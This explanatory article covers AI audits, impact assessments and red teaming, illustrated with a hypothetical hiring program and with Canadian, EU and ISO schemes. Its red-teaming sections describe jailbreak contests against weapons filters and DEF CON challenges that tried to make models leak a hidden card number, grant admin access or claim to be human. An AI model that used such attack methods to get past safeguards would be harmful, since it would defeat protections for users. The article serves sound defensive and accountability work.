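# Scope and Assessor Independence in AI Audits, Red Teaming and Impact Assessments

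## What is assessed, who assesses it, and for what purpose

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank job applicants, online platforms use it to choose which posts people see, and a few companies build general-purpose models that people consult about almost anything. The people affected can rarely inspect the software, so they depend on others to examine it. An AI assessment is any organised effort to measure an AI system or the organisation behind it, or to check claims about them. Three practices make up most of the field. An impact assessment is a documented process that identifies whom a system may affect, how, how badly, and what the people in charge will do about it. In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system fail or cause harm. An audit systematically examines evidence against stated criteria (standards, rules or claims) and reaches a conclusion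 that others can rely on.

Scope and the assessor's independence from the organisation under examination largely determine what an AI audit, red teaming exercise or impact assessment can show. Scope means which questions the assessor asks and what the assessor examines.

### Model, system and organisation

In a hypothetical case, a software firm sells a program that scores job applications, and a large retailer buys it to fill posts in its shops. The model is a statistical procedure that the firm trained on the applications of people whom earlier customers had hired or turned down. It takes the text of an application and returns a number from 0 to 100. The system consists of the model, the web form, the code that extracts text from uploaded CVs, the cut-off score below which no recruiter sees an application, and the screen on which recruiters view the rest. The organisation is the people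 and procedures behind the system, such as the manager who sets the cut-off and the office that answers complaints from rejected applicants.

The software firm is the developer, the organisation that builds an AI system, and the retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses it. One company can be both, as the firm would be if it used the system to score its own job applicants.

Harm can enter at any level. The model may give low scores to people with gaps in their employment because past employers turned such people away. The extraction code may garble CVs laid out in two columns, so that even a sound model scores those applicants near zero. Or all the software may work as designed, but the retailer sets the cut-off so high that meaningless differences in score decide who gets an interview. Testing the model alone would not reveal the garbled CVs or the careless cut-off. *Frontier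 AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole system and organisation after examining only one part. The paper is about the most advanced AI companies, where a model can do harm inside the company without ever reaching the public, but the mistake is just as easy to make with a modest hiring program. The split between developer and deployer makes the mistake easier. The firm holds the model and the training data, the retailer holds the cut-off and the record of whom it hired, and an assessor invited by only one of them may never see what the other holds.

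### Measuring, checking and giving confidence

Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation from verification. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that operates it. For example, an assessor can evaluate the hiring program by computing the average score for women and for men, or by changing the name on an application and recording how much the score changes. Verification establishes whether a particular claim is true. If the developer claims in its brochure that the model never receives applicants' names, an assessor can check by inspecting the data that enters the model. "Assessment" covers either activity or both, whether rigorous or informal.

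Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can easily pass verification by claiming very little. A developer that claims only to have "considered fairness" will always pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors of AI companies to judge systems and practices against outside standards as well as the companies' own statements.

An audit is more formal than assessments in general. The international guideline on auditing, ISO 19011, quoted in ANSI's *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained*, defines it as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far it meets the criteria. By this definition, an engineer who spends an afternoon feeding odd CVs to the hiring program has assessed it but not audited it. It is less clear whether an audit has to come from outside the company. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a British survey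 of assessment methods, describes algorithmic audits as a form of external scrutiny. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, accept an audit by a company's own employees, provided they work separately enough from the people who built the system.

Assurance is the justified confidence that an assessment gives to people who did not take part in it, such as the retailer's board, a regulator or an applicant. It differs from the finding itself. If the engineer who built the model and a university team with no ties to the firm computed the same error rate, the retailer would still have better reason to rely on the university team's figure.

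### Four purposes

People want assessments for different reasons, which they often leave unstated. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) is a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-rights and civil-liberties group in Washington. It sorts the aims that researchers, advocates, policymakers and practitioners have for assessments into four groups: to inform, to evaluate, to communicate and to change behaviour.

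An assessment done to inform is meant to find out what a system is like, which risks it carries, and how large or common they are. For example, before the hiring program goes on sale, the developer might invite recruiters and disabled jobseekers to submit whatever applications they like and note what goes wrong. The result is a list of issues to investigate, with no pass mark.

Bogen uses "evaluate" to mean judging whether something is good enough, beyond just measuring it. Suppose the developer has added a filter that strips names and photographs from applications. An assessor runs a thousand applications through the filter and compares the share of names it misses with a limit the developer set beforehand. Bogen advises assessors to set the limit before the test because choosing it afterwards makes it easier to explain away an unwelcome result.

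Communicating means making a system and its effects understandable to people outside the process. The developer might publish its error rates in a form that lets the retailer's purchasing department compare them with a rival product's, or send them to a regulator studying hiring software in general.

Changing behaviour takes some kind of pressure, such as a fine, bad publicity, evidence for a lawsuit, or a law that keeps a product off the market until it passes a test. If a rejected applicant's lawyer uses an audit of the hiring program to support a discrimination claim, the audit creates this kind of pressure, whatever the auditor intended.

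The purpose of an assessment ought to determine its design, and Bogen gives red teaming as an example. A developer that hopes to discover unforeseen harms needs a varied group of testers, freedom for them to choose what they test, and realistic conditions, while one that wants to know whether a safeguard holds may do better with a few specialists, exact definitions and a fixed protocol. For the hiring program, the search for unforeseen harms might involve jobseekers from many trades, and the test of a safeguard might involve experts who hide text in a CV to raise its score. A requirement to "red team the program" would not specify which of these the developer should carry out.

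Laws tend to serve several purposes at once. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that did not become law, would have required developers of very large models to test for catastrophic harms and take safety measures in response. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance, and the state's attorney general could have requested the audit reports and sued over violations. Bogen infers from these provisions that the drafters wanted to reduce risk, judge whether companies' internal processes were adequate, and produce evidence for enforcement.

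Almost every purpose on the list also depends on somebody acting on the findings. In Bogen's account, public-interest advocates count on regulators to enforce, while commercial developers tend to regard assessment as a voluntary way to manage business risk. However, research that Bogen cites found that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own internal evaluations.

### Scope and independence

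An assessment's scope includes the harms, components, versions and period it covers. A narrow assessment of the hiring program might compare how often women and men passed the cut-off last year. A broad one might examine how the program affects anyone who applies for a job at the retailer. Bogen divides this range, from broad to narrow, into four bands: exploratory, structured, focused and specific. The narrow assessment yields a figure that a court or customer can compare with a threshold. The broad one can reveal harms that nobody foresaw, but its findings are harder to compare and easier for critics to dismiss as unrigorous.

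Independence is the degree to which the developer or deployer being assessed lacks control over the assessor's selection, questions, evidence, pay and report. A developer's own engineers have little independence. A journalist who secretly sends invented job applications to a retailer has a great deal, but sees only who gets an interview and has to guess the scores and the cut-off. Bogen's talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025) presents this as the standard trade-off, in which outsiders can raise concerns without fear of retaliation from the company but often lack the technical access needed for a deeper investigation.

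An assessment's scope and its assessor's independence can vary separately, but people often conflate them and tend to assume that an outside assessment must be thorough. A company's own staff can search very widely for harms before a product's release, while New York City's law on hiring software requires an independent auditor to calculate a narrow set of ratios.

### How a favourable report can mislead

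The retailer now receives a report that finds no fault with the hiring program. Even if the assessor made no measurement errors, the report can mislead in two ways. The assessor's questions may not have covered the harm. Or the assessor may have found the harm, and somebody softened the finding or left it out before the report reached the retailer.

An audit can miss harms that fall outside its questions even when everyone involved acts in good faith. For example, an auditor might accurately report that a program gives women and men equal scores, but not check whether it turns away people who took a year off work for cancer treatment, which it does.

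Something similar happened in facial recognition, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, regularly tested commercial software but for years did not measure how accuracy differed between demographic groups. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), NIST therefore missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. It began to measure these differences only after *Gender Shades*, an outside study of face-analysis products, drew attention to them. NIST was not selling the software, so a more independent tester would not have helped unless it also measured those differences. A company can also deliberately publicise results from a test that does not cover the complaints against it. *Outsider Oversight* describes how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company,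 used a civil-liberties organisation's test method to advertise perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, while the legal actions against it concerned how it had gathered people's photographs.

A softened finding is harder to document because the reader doesn't have the evidence that would reveal it. For example, a consultancy might discover how the hiring program treats gaps in employment and describe this in a draft sent to the developer, but the final version might mention only "opportunities for further refinement". This can happen without anyone lying. Bogen notes that auditors with full editorial control may still soften their findings because they hope for more work from the same client, or from other companies that are watching.

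HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its video-interview assessments. HireVue released the report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement before opening it, and the report did not disclose how much influence the company had over the description of the findings. This does not prove that the findings were softened, but readers cannot rule it out, which is a problem for a document meant to persuade outsiders. Brundage and colleagues make the same criticism of the most advanced AI developers, whose public disclosures rarely allow outsiders to judge whether negative findings were "softened or withheld".

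The two failures also need different remedies. Widening an assessment's scope does not stop an assessor from softening the findings, and a fully independent auditor who is asked only one question will miss problems outside it. However, the two failures can share a cause. Bogen warns that organisations free to decide how to test their own systems may choose in advance the methods most likely to make them look good. In that case, the assessment misses a harm because the organisation being assessed set the scope.

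### First, second and third parties

The usual shorthand for an assessor's independence is first, second or third party. In a first-party assessment, the organisation examines its own system, as when the developer's staff examine the hiring program. A second-party assessor has a contract or business tie to that organisation, such as a retailer that tests the program before renewing its contract. A third-party assessor, such as a regulator, has no stake in the result.

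These labels are rough, and any of the three can apply to the most common kind of assessor, a consultancy that the developer hires and pays. ANSI, following the practice of standards bodies, calls an audit first-party when a consultant conducts it on the organisation's behalf and for the organisation's own purposes, and typically uses "second party" for a customer who inspects a supplier. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, classes the consultancy as a second party because it has a contract with the developer. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for outside auditors even where the developer gives them access under a contract. The labels also miss differences inside a company, where an in-house audit team with a duty to limit business risk may scrutinise a system more closely than the product team that wants to launch it.

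Sources also define "internal" and "external" differently. For Birhane and colleagues, an internal auditor has a contractual relationship with the audit's target and an external auditor does not. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) define an internal auditor as one from within the organisation, an external auditor as an independent party that the organisation hires, and a third-party auditor as one it has not hired. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to hire auditors, whom Birhane and colleagues class as internal and Cen and Alur class as external.

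Raji and colleagues seem right to conclude from this confusion that one should examine the particular arrangements rather than rely on the label. Otherwise, audits can become what Bogen calls "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence", in which a legislature or a company can point to an audit although nobody has agreed on what the auditor had to do. This matters now because, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, several of the largest AI companies have agreed under a White House accord to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Auditors hired by the companies would be internal in Birhane and colleagues' terminology.

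## How impact assessments are carried out

The organisation that plans to build or use a system usually writes the impact assessment, ideally before anybody depends on the system. Its writers have to forecast, whereas an auditor mostly examines something that already exists. Nobody knows how many good applicants the retailer's hiring program will turn away until it has run for some months, so part of any assessment written beforehand is informed guesswork. The assessment should end in decisions about what to change and whether to go ahead. Some governments also ask outside experts to check the finished assessment, which makes the process more like an audit.

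Impact assessment comes from environmental law. Since 1970 the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to describe the likely environmental effects of a major project, such as a dam, and to consider alternatives before approving it. Human rights impact assessments later applied the method to people's rights, often through interviews with those whom a mine or factory would affect. Designers of AI assessments borrowed from both. The University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government* reports that the researchers who helped design peer review for Canada's AI assessment found no other government doing anything like it, so they studied privacy and environmental assessments. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, based its own method on human rights impact assessment. Timing is a known weakness of the older practices. The Scottish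 Government's literature review, *Impact assessment in governments*, reports a complaint, made in several studies, that officials assessed impacts after they had made the key decisions.

### The steps

The retailer would start by describing how it means to use the hiring program, including which jobs it would cover, what cut-off it would apply, and what power recruiters would have to overrule a score. The description has to cover the use as well as the product, because ranking forty candidates for a manager's post differs from filtering forty thousand applications for seasonal work, even if the software is identical.

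Next, the retailer lists the people affected. The list starts with applicants but also includes recruiters, who may lose the habit of reading CVs, and blind jobseekers who give up because their screen reader cannot handle the web form. The retailer then lists the harms each group might suffer. It can work from a published list of rights or known harms, but it will probably learn more by asking some of the people affected.

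Assessors rate each harm by how severe and how likely it is. In human rights practice, severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and how hard it would be to put right. Assessors can sometimes use a test to estimate likelihood. If the retailer runs 400 old CVs through the extraction code and 30 come out garbled, it can estimate the error rate at 7.5%. The retailer will find it harder to estimate how heavily the model penalises career gaps, because the developer holds the model and the training data. Many assessors score severity and likelihood from one to five and multiply the two. The product depends on judgements, such as whether to give a three or a four, even though it looks like a measurement.

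The retailer can then choose mitigations. A recruiter could read every CV that the code fails to extract properly, or the retailer could lower the cut-off or not use the program for certain jobs. Someone with the authority to refuse decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The retailer then publishes the assessment, if it is willing or legally required to, and revisits it when the developer releases a new model, when managers extend the program to other jobs, or when complaints reveal a harm that nobody listed. Starting the assessment early matters because changes become harder to make. Before signing the contract, the retailer can demand better extraction code or refuse to sign, but afterwards it may be able to do little more than change the cut-off.

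### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government has turned these steps into a questionnaire that produces a score, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, launched in 2019, covers federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, which are those that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department must complete an AIA and publish the result before such a system goes live. The retailer has no such duty because it is a private company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that amendments in 2023 extended the directive to the government's internal services, so a federal department that bought the same program to screen its own job applicants would probably have to complete an AIA.

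The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last modified in May 2026, has 65 questions about risks and 41 about mitigation. Each answer carries points.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
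| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

If the department has earned at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of the 77), the current score is the raw impact score minus 15%. Otherwise, the current score equals the raw score. The current score as a percentage of the maximum determines which of four impact levels applies.

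Suppose the department's answers about the hiring program give a raw score of 90, which is 53% of 169 and falls in Level III, "high impact". With 61 mitigation points the score stays at 90. With 62 it drops to 76.5, or 45%, and the program lands in Level II, "moderate impact". The level determines the safeguards that the department must adopt:

| Level | Impact | Share of maximum score | Peer review | Final decision |
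|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone |
| III | High | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | At least two experts, writing separate reports | A human must decide |

In the example, a single mitigation point determines whether a human has to make the final hiring decision. Mitigation can have a similar effect at lower scores. A raw score of 49 is 29% of the maximum, which would require a peer review, but the deduction lowers it to just under 25%, and the department no longer needs a reviewer.

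Other duties increase with the level. Under the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments had to tell the public about automated decisions at Level II and above. A Level III system needed approval from the head of the department, and a Level IV system from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable.

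The deduction is defensible because it gives departments a reason to build safeguards. But each department awards itself the points, and can thereby avoid the review in which someone else would have checked its answers. The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot describe. But on the risk questions, a department that bought the hiring program without learning how the developer trained it could get a lower risk score than one that had asked.

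The department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch, to confirm that the answers describe the system it built. It publishes the second version. After that, it must review the assessment on a schedule it sets and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### Peer review in Canada

At Level II and above, the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* instructs peer reviewers to begin by comparing the questionnaire answers with the supporting documents and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they stop until the department has dealt with them. They then look at matters such as data quality, fairness, privacy and the department's plans for managing risk. They should have access to the model "where possible", but they need not reproduce its outputs. The guide suggests allowing one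 to three months.

The department finds and selects the reviewers, drafts the statement of work and supplies the documents. Reviewers may be academics, civil-society researchers, officials from other parts of government or paid contractors. They must disclose conflicts of interest, which under the guide include being paid for the review, and the department decides whether it can manage the conflict. The guide advises departments to look outside their own staff and to be wary of two departments reviewing each other's systems. The department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before launch, but publishing its own response is optional.

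This gives the public more information than the earlier rules did. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies identified two weaknesses in those rules. Departments had no duty to publish peer reviews, and it was unclear when they had to release their assessments. The 2023 amendments dealt with both, but Level I, the lowest level, still requires no peer review, so no peer reviewer will see a department's mistaken answers if they produce a Level I rating.

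### What completed assessments contained

Departments were slow to carry out assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that the government had received only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself, and that the Department of National Defence had failed to complete one. Western News (2024) reported that departments had published only 18 by April 2024, five years after the directive's launch. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, which drew on interviews with the officials in charge, counted 22 later that year, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

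In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems, with 409 entries. The difference between 22 and 409 suggests that most of the government's AI use has no published impact assessment, but it is not a count of violations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that departments use 86% of the registered systems internally to improve efficiency. Many of those may never affect a decision about anybody's rights or interests.

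The content of the published assessments has also drawn criticism. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined the assessment of a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. The assessment consisted largely of yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, with little about why the tool might go wrong. Readers could see that officials considered the risk modest, but not what factors they had taken into account. The government responded to such complaints in its June 2025 revision of the questionnaire, which has more detailed questions and more space for explanations.

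The most thorough study of a completed assessment is *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the assessment and peer review of software that sorts applications to visit Canada by complexity. The software can find an applicant eligible but cannot refuse anyone, and an officer makes every final decision. The immigration department's answers placed the software at Level II, and the department rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 risk questions invited a long answer. The department reported testing for bias and keeping audit trails, but repeatedly noted that these materials were not public.

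The National Research Council, another federal body, carried out the peer review. It concentrated on how the department had built the model and gave much less attention to how officers behave once the software has sorted the applications. The council praised the documentation and suggested trying more complex techniques, but the department kept its simpler decision tree because officials could explain it.

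Das and colleagues read these documents alongside posts by visa applicants on Reddit. Applicants compared waiting times and tried to work out how much money they needed in the bank. One had a time-sensitive job offer, and another, who was pregnant, worried that her parents would not get visas in time for the birth. "Little to no impact" does not describe a delay or refusal well for people in such situations. The posts are weaker evidence about the software, because they were not a representative sample and concerned the whole visa process, in which officers issue the refusals. The study cannot establish that automated sorting made anybody wait longer. It does give good reason to include delay on the list of harms, and the department could have discovered this by reading the same forums.

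### Europe's duty and the international standard

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. These deployers are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The impact assessment is separate from the conformity assessment, in which the developer checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

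The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It must also set out the specific risks of harm to those groups, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The assessment does not produce a score. The deployer reports the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, using a template that the EU's AI Office is to provide. Deployers that are public authorities must also put a summary in an EU database.

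Hiring software counts as high-risk under the Act, but Article 27 covers only some of the organisations that could harm people with it. The article would apply to a city council that bought a hiring program, but not to an ordinary private retailer using the same one.

Under the Act, the duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. Dutch public bodies had already piloted a similar assessment of their own. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) reported that these pilots showed a need for more exchange between organisations, particularly where several municipalities use the same algorithm, and recommended exploring how to align the Dutch method with Article 27. The Act allows a deployer to rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases. This would save municipalities from duplicating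 work, but it also makes it easy to adopt an assessment written for a town with different residents and procedures.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, offers guidance to organisations of any kind. Much of it covers how to manage assessments, including who is responsible for them, when to repeat them, which sensitive uses need senior approval, and how the results should inform the organisation's other risk work. It also advises assessors to record benefits as well as harms, and to consider failures and foreseeable misuse alongside normal operation. Because the standard contains recommendations rather than requirements, an auditor cannot certify a company against it. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires impact assessments and allows certification. The certificate covers the company's management system, so a certified company may still have written a poor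 assessment of a particular product.

### Letting a panel ask the questions

In all these schemes, organisations mostly assess themselves. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed an alternative for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned collection of scans from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Companies and researchers would have to complete an impact assessment before they could access the scans to develop AI.

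The applicants would first work through a set of questions on their own, describing the project and imagining how it could help or harm patients. The platform's data access committee would filter out unsuitable applications. The remaining applicants would then present their projects at a workshop, where a panel of patients and members of the public would question them and suggest harms and benefits they had missed. The applicants would revise the assessment in response. The committee would read it, decide whether to grant access, and publish it. The applicants would update it as the project developed.

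Suppose a company wants scans to train a program that detects lung cancer. Its engineers would probably think of false alarms and missed tumours. A patient on the panel might ask what happens at a hospital with older scanners, or who tells someone about a shadow the program found by accident. The company would have to answer before it received any data, which gives the design more force than ordinary consultation. In Canada's questionnaire, consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and a department can reach the 62 it needs for the deduction without any of them.

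The panel's members see only what applicants choose to present, they do not test the software, and the committee makes the decision. The method also relies on a gatekeeper that has something applicants want, and the retailer faces no such gatekeeper because it can buy its hiring program. In *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms*, the Ada Lovelace Institute drew on its NHS work to argue that impact assessments are useful for entrenching accountability, but warned that several questions needed answers before governments adopted them more widely.

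### Is self-assessment a formality?

Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar, made the best-known case for doubting impact assessments in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). A regulator needs the company's cooperation because only the company knows its system well enough to assess it. This gives the company a great deal of discretion, which it will tend to use to limit its legal liability and protect its profits. A lawyer at the hiring software firm, for instance, might advise against writing down that the model penalises career gaps, since a rejected applicant could later use the document in court. The firm could then complete every section of the form without recording the model's most important problem.

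In Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that an organisation is accountable only if it answers to some forum, such as a regulator or a court, that can judge its conduct and impose consequences. By this standard, a retailer that writes a candid assessment but shows it to nobody has not been held to account. They break an assessment regime into ten components, including its timing, its assessors, public consultation and redress for harm, and describe how each can fail.

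Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that impacts are constructs devised to evaluate a system, and that they can diverge from the harms people actually suffer. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a face recognition company that promises a difference in accuracy of no more than 10% between young Black women and older white men. The company can measure this difference, but the measurement leaves out the distress of people whom the software repeatedly misidentifies and any money they lose as a result.

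Defenders reply that self-assessment can bring about changes that no outsider can make. Bogen points out that insiders have direct access to the system and can deal with risks early, and that their work leaves documents for later scrutiny. The evidence for early changes is thin. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), 38 university students played roles such as product manager and completed existing assessment forms for imaginary AI systems. The exercise changed some of their views about the risks and how much responsibility AI experts bear. But the students did not face product delays or pressure from a manager, so the experiment could not show whether a real team would act on its new opinions.

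There is better evidence that the documents are useful. In the World Privacy Forum's report on Canada, Kaye describes an immigration lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand the systems that affect clients. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that the government used assessments as one of the sources for its AI register. The critical study of the visa software was possible only because the immigration department had published its answers and the peer review. Selbst himself accepts this part of the defence. He expects early mitigation to be difficult in the short term, but thinks even incomplete compliance would produce documents that policymakers could learn from.

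The defence works only if other people can read the assessment and act on it. A private bank that completes an Article 27 assessment will report the results to a regulator, but its customers may never see them. Under the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration*, a public authority would still write its own assessment, but the rules also provide for an expert audit, publication, a supervisory authority and a route for complaints.

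## How red teaming is carried out

Red teamers try to make a system fail, whereas the writers of an impact assessment mostly reason about what could go wrong. The name comes from the US military, which by the 1960s used "red team" for staff who modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later adopted it for simulated attacks. A red teaming exercise produces a set of failures and a record of how the testers caused them, but not an overall judgement of the system. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites an older warning from computer security that people may share less about a system's weaknesses if they mistake red teaming for an audit.

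### Unforeseen harms and known safeguards

Bogen distinguishes between red teaming to discover unforeseen harms and red teaming to test a known safeguard. The two aims call for different testers, instructions and scoring.

OpenAI gave some testers of its GPT-4o model an open-ended task. Bogen quotes the company's instruction to "carry out exploratory capability discovery", although the same testers also had to test existing safeguards. The number of problems found in such a search is not very informative, because it depends on how long people looked.

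Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 was meant to test filters that block questions about chemical, biological, radioactive and nuclear weapons, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Participants had a week to find a single method that would get past the filters consistently. To pass each of the eight levels, they had to get the model to answer a question on these subjects. Finding a different kind of flaw, such as the model giving women worse career advice, would not have counted.

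Testers given an open brief may still search narrowly. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A developer that wants a wider search may have to give testers more time or pay them for finding new kinds of harm.

### Running an exercise

Suppose the developer wants to know whether applicants can cheat the hiring program. It should first write a threat description that specifies who the adversary is, what they want, and what they can see and do. One adversary might be a single applicant who has only the web form and wants to pass the cut-off without the right qualifications. Another might be an agency that submits hundreds of applications and learns from the results. A program that withstands the applicant could still fail against the agency. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for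 red teaming requirements matched to the strength of the adversary, from persistent non-state groups up to well-resourced nation states.

Testers need skills suited to the exercise. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 80 people to test whether AI applications would leak confidential data, in English and in the region's other languages. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), partner institutes in 14 countries nominated testers proficient in English and a regional language, with backgrounds ranging from cybersecurity to linguistics. The organisers trained them before the contest.

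The developer also decides what access to give. Testers may use the finished product or a version without its safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows what the model could do if they failed, but not whether they would fail. Rules of engagement set out what testers may attack and which tools they may use. IMDA prohibited attempts to overload the applications and did not let testers collaborate. For the hiring program, testers should work on a copy so that no real applicant loses an interview.

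Testers then record the version of the system and the input and output of every attempt, including unsuccessful ones, because calculating a failure rate requires the total number of attempts. They should also repeat their attempts, since IMDA's testers found that identical prompts sometimes leaked data and sometimes did not.

To grade the attempts, the developer needs to define failure beforehand. Here, a failure might be a score above the cut-off for an application that an experienced recruiter would reject. People or programs can do the grading. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a 2025 contest on AI agents in which AI systems judged the attempts first and experts from government institutes could hear appeals.

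Finally, somebody has to fix the problems and test again. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that a small code change can often repair ordinary software, whereas many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. They recommend treating such a weakness as a whole class of attacks and adding layers of protection around the model. If the developer blocks only the exact applications that fooled the program, it will pass a retest with those applications even if similar ones could still fool it. The testers therefore need time to devise new attacks on the repaired version, and somebody should check that it has not started to turn away honest applicants.

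### Four kinds of red team

A company's own red team can start early and test the whole product. Microsoft's team has tested more than 100 products, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how it imitates real attacks on complete systems as well as testing models. But the company chooses the team's targets and pays its salaries, and Feffer and colleagues suspect that such a team may never recommend blocking a release. Outsiders may be more willing to recommend it, but they often have no power to enforce the recommendation.

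Hired experts bring knowledge the company lacks, such as of medicine or national security. They often get more time than members of the public. Two of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied ran for six or seven months before release, while crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. However, the company selects and pays the experts, and may restrict what they publish. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan, an AI security firm in Pittsburgh, runs private contests for leading AI developers in which vetted testers sign nondisclosure agreements.

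At a public event the company does not pick the testers, but it may still supply the models, help write the tasks and pay for the prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's public contest, which opened in October 2026. Participants may also become less representative of the public. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, but attacking current systems takes more technical skill. The firm's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. People who test a product uninvited are freer to choose their questions, though they may lack legal protection.

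In automated red teaming, a program generates the attacks and often another program grades the responses. Of 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues classified, 42 combined brute-force testing with AI, typically by having a model write test cases or look for errors in another model's output. A developer can run thousands of such tests overnight and repeat them after every update. But a grading program may recognise only the kinds of failure in its training data, so automation is better for testing known safeguards than for finding unforeseen harms. The independence of automated red teaming depends on who runs it. If the hiring software firm chooses both programs, the exercise is as much a self-assessment as one run by its own staff. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) proposes making red teaming part of a company's certified management system, so that it continues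 when staff change and independent auditors can check it.

### The DEF CON event of 2023

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, took part in what was then the largest public red teaming exercise on AI. Three organisations, SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence, ran it with White House support. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the developers of the language models as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Contestants had 50 minutes each, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, and could choose among 21 challenges. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the number of conversations for each challenge, which by subject come to:

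| Subject | What contestants tried to make the model do | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| False information (8 challenges) | Get maths wrong; invent places; misinform about politics, economics, law or citizens' rights; defame someone; contradict itself | 5,957 |
| False claims about itself (2) | Claim to be human; claim professional qualifications | 2,117 |
| Bias and human rights (5) | Call some groups less valuable; use stereotypes; excuse human rights violations; overcorrect for minority groups; behave worse in another language | 2,627 |
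| Security and privacy (6) | Reveal a hidden credit card number; grant administrator access; help with surveillance; give bad security advice; respond harmfully to a known attack; respond harmfully to a new one | 6,768 |

In all, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations. They submitted 6,384 for grading, and the judges accepted 2,702 as successful, or 42%. (The slides give 45%, which does not match their counts.) ITPro Today reported that contestants succeeded in 76% of submissions on faulty maths and 45% of those on legal misinformation. These percentages do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use, since people submitted only the conversations they thought had worked.

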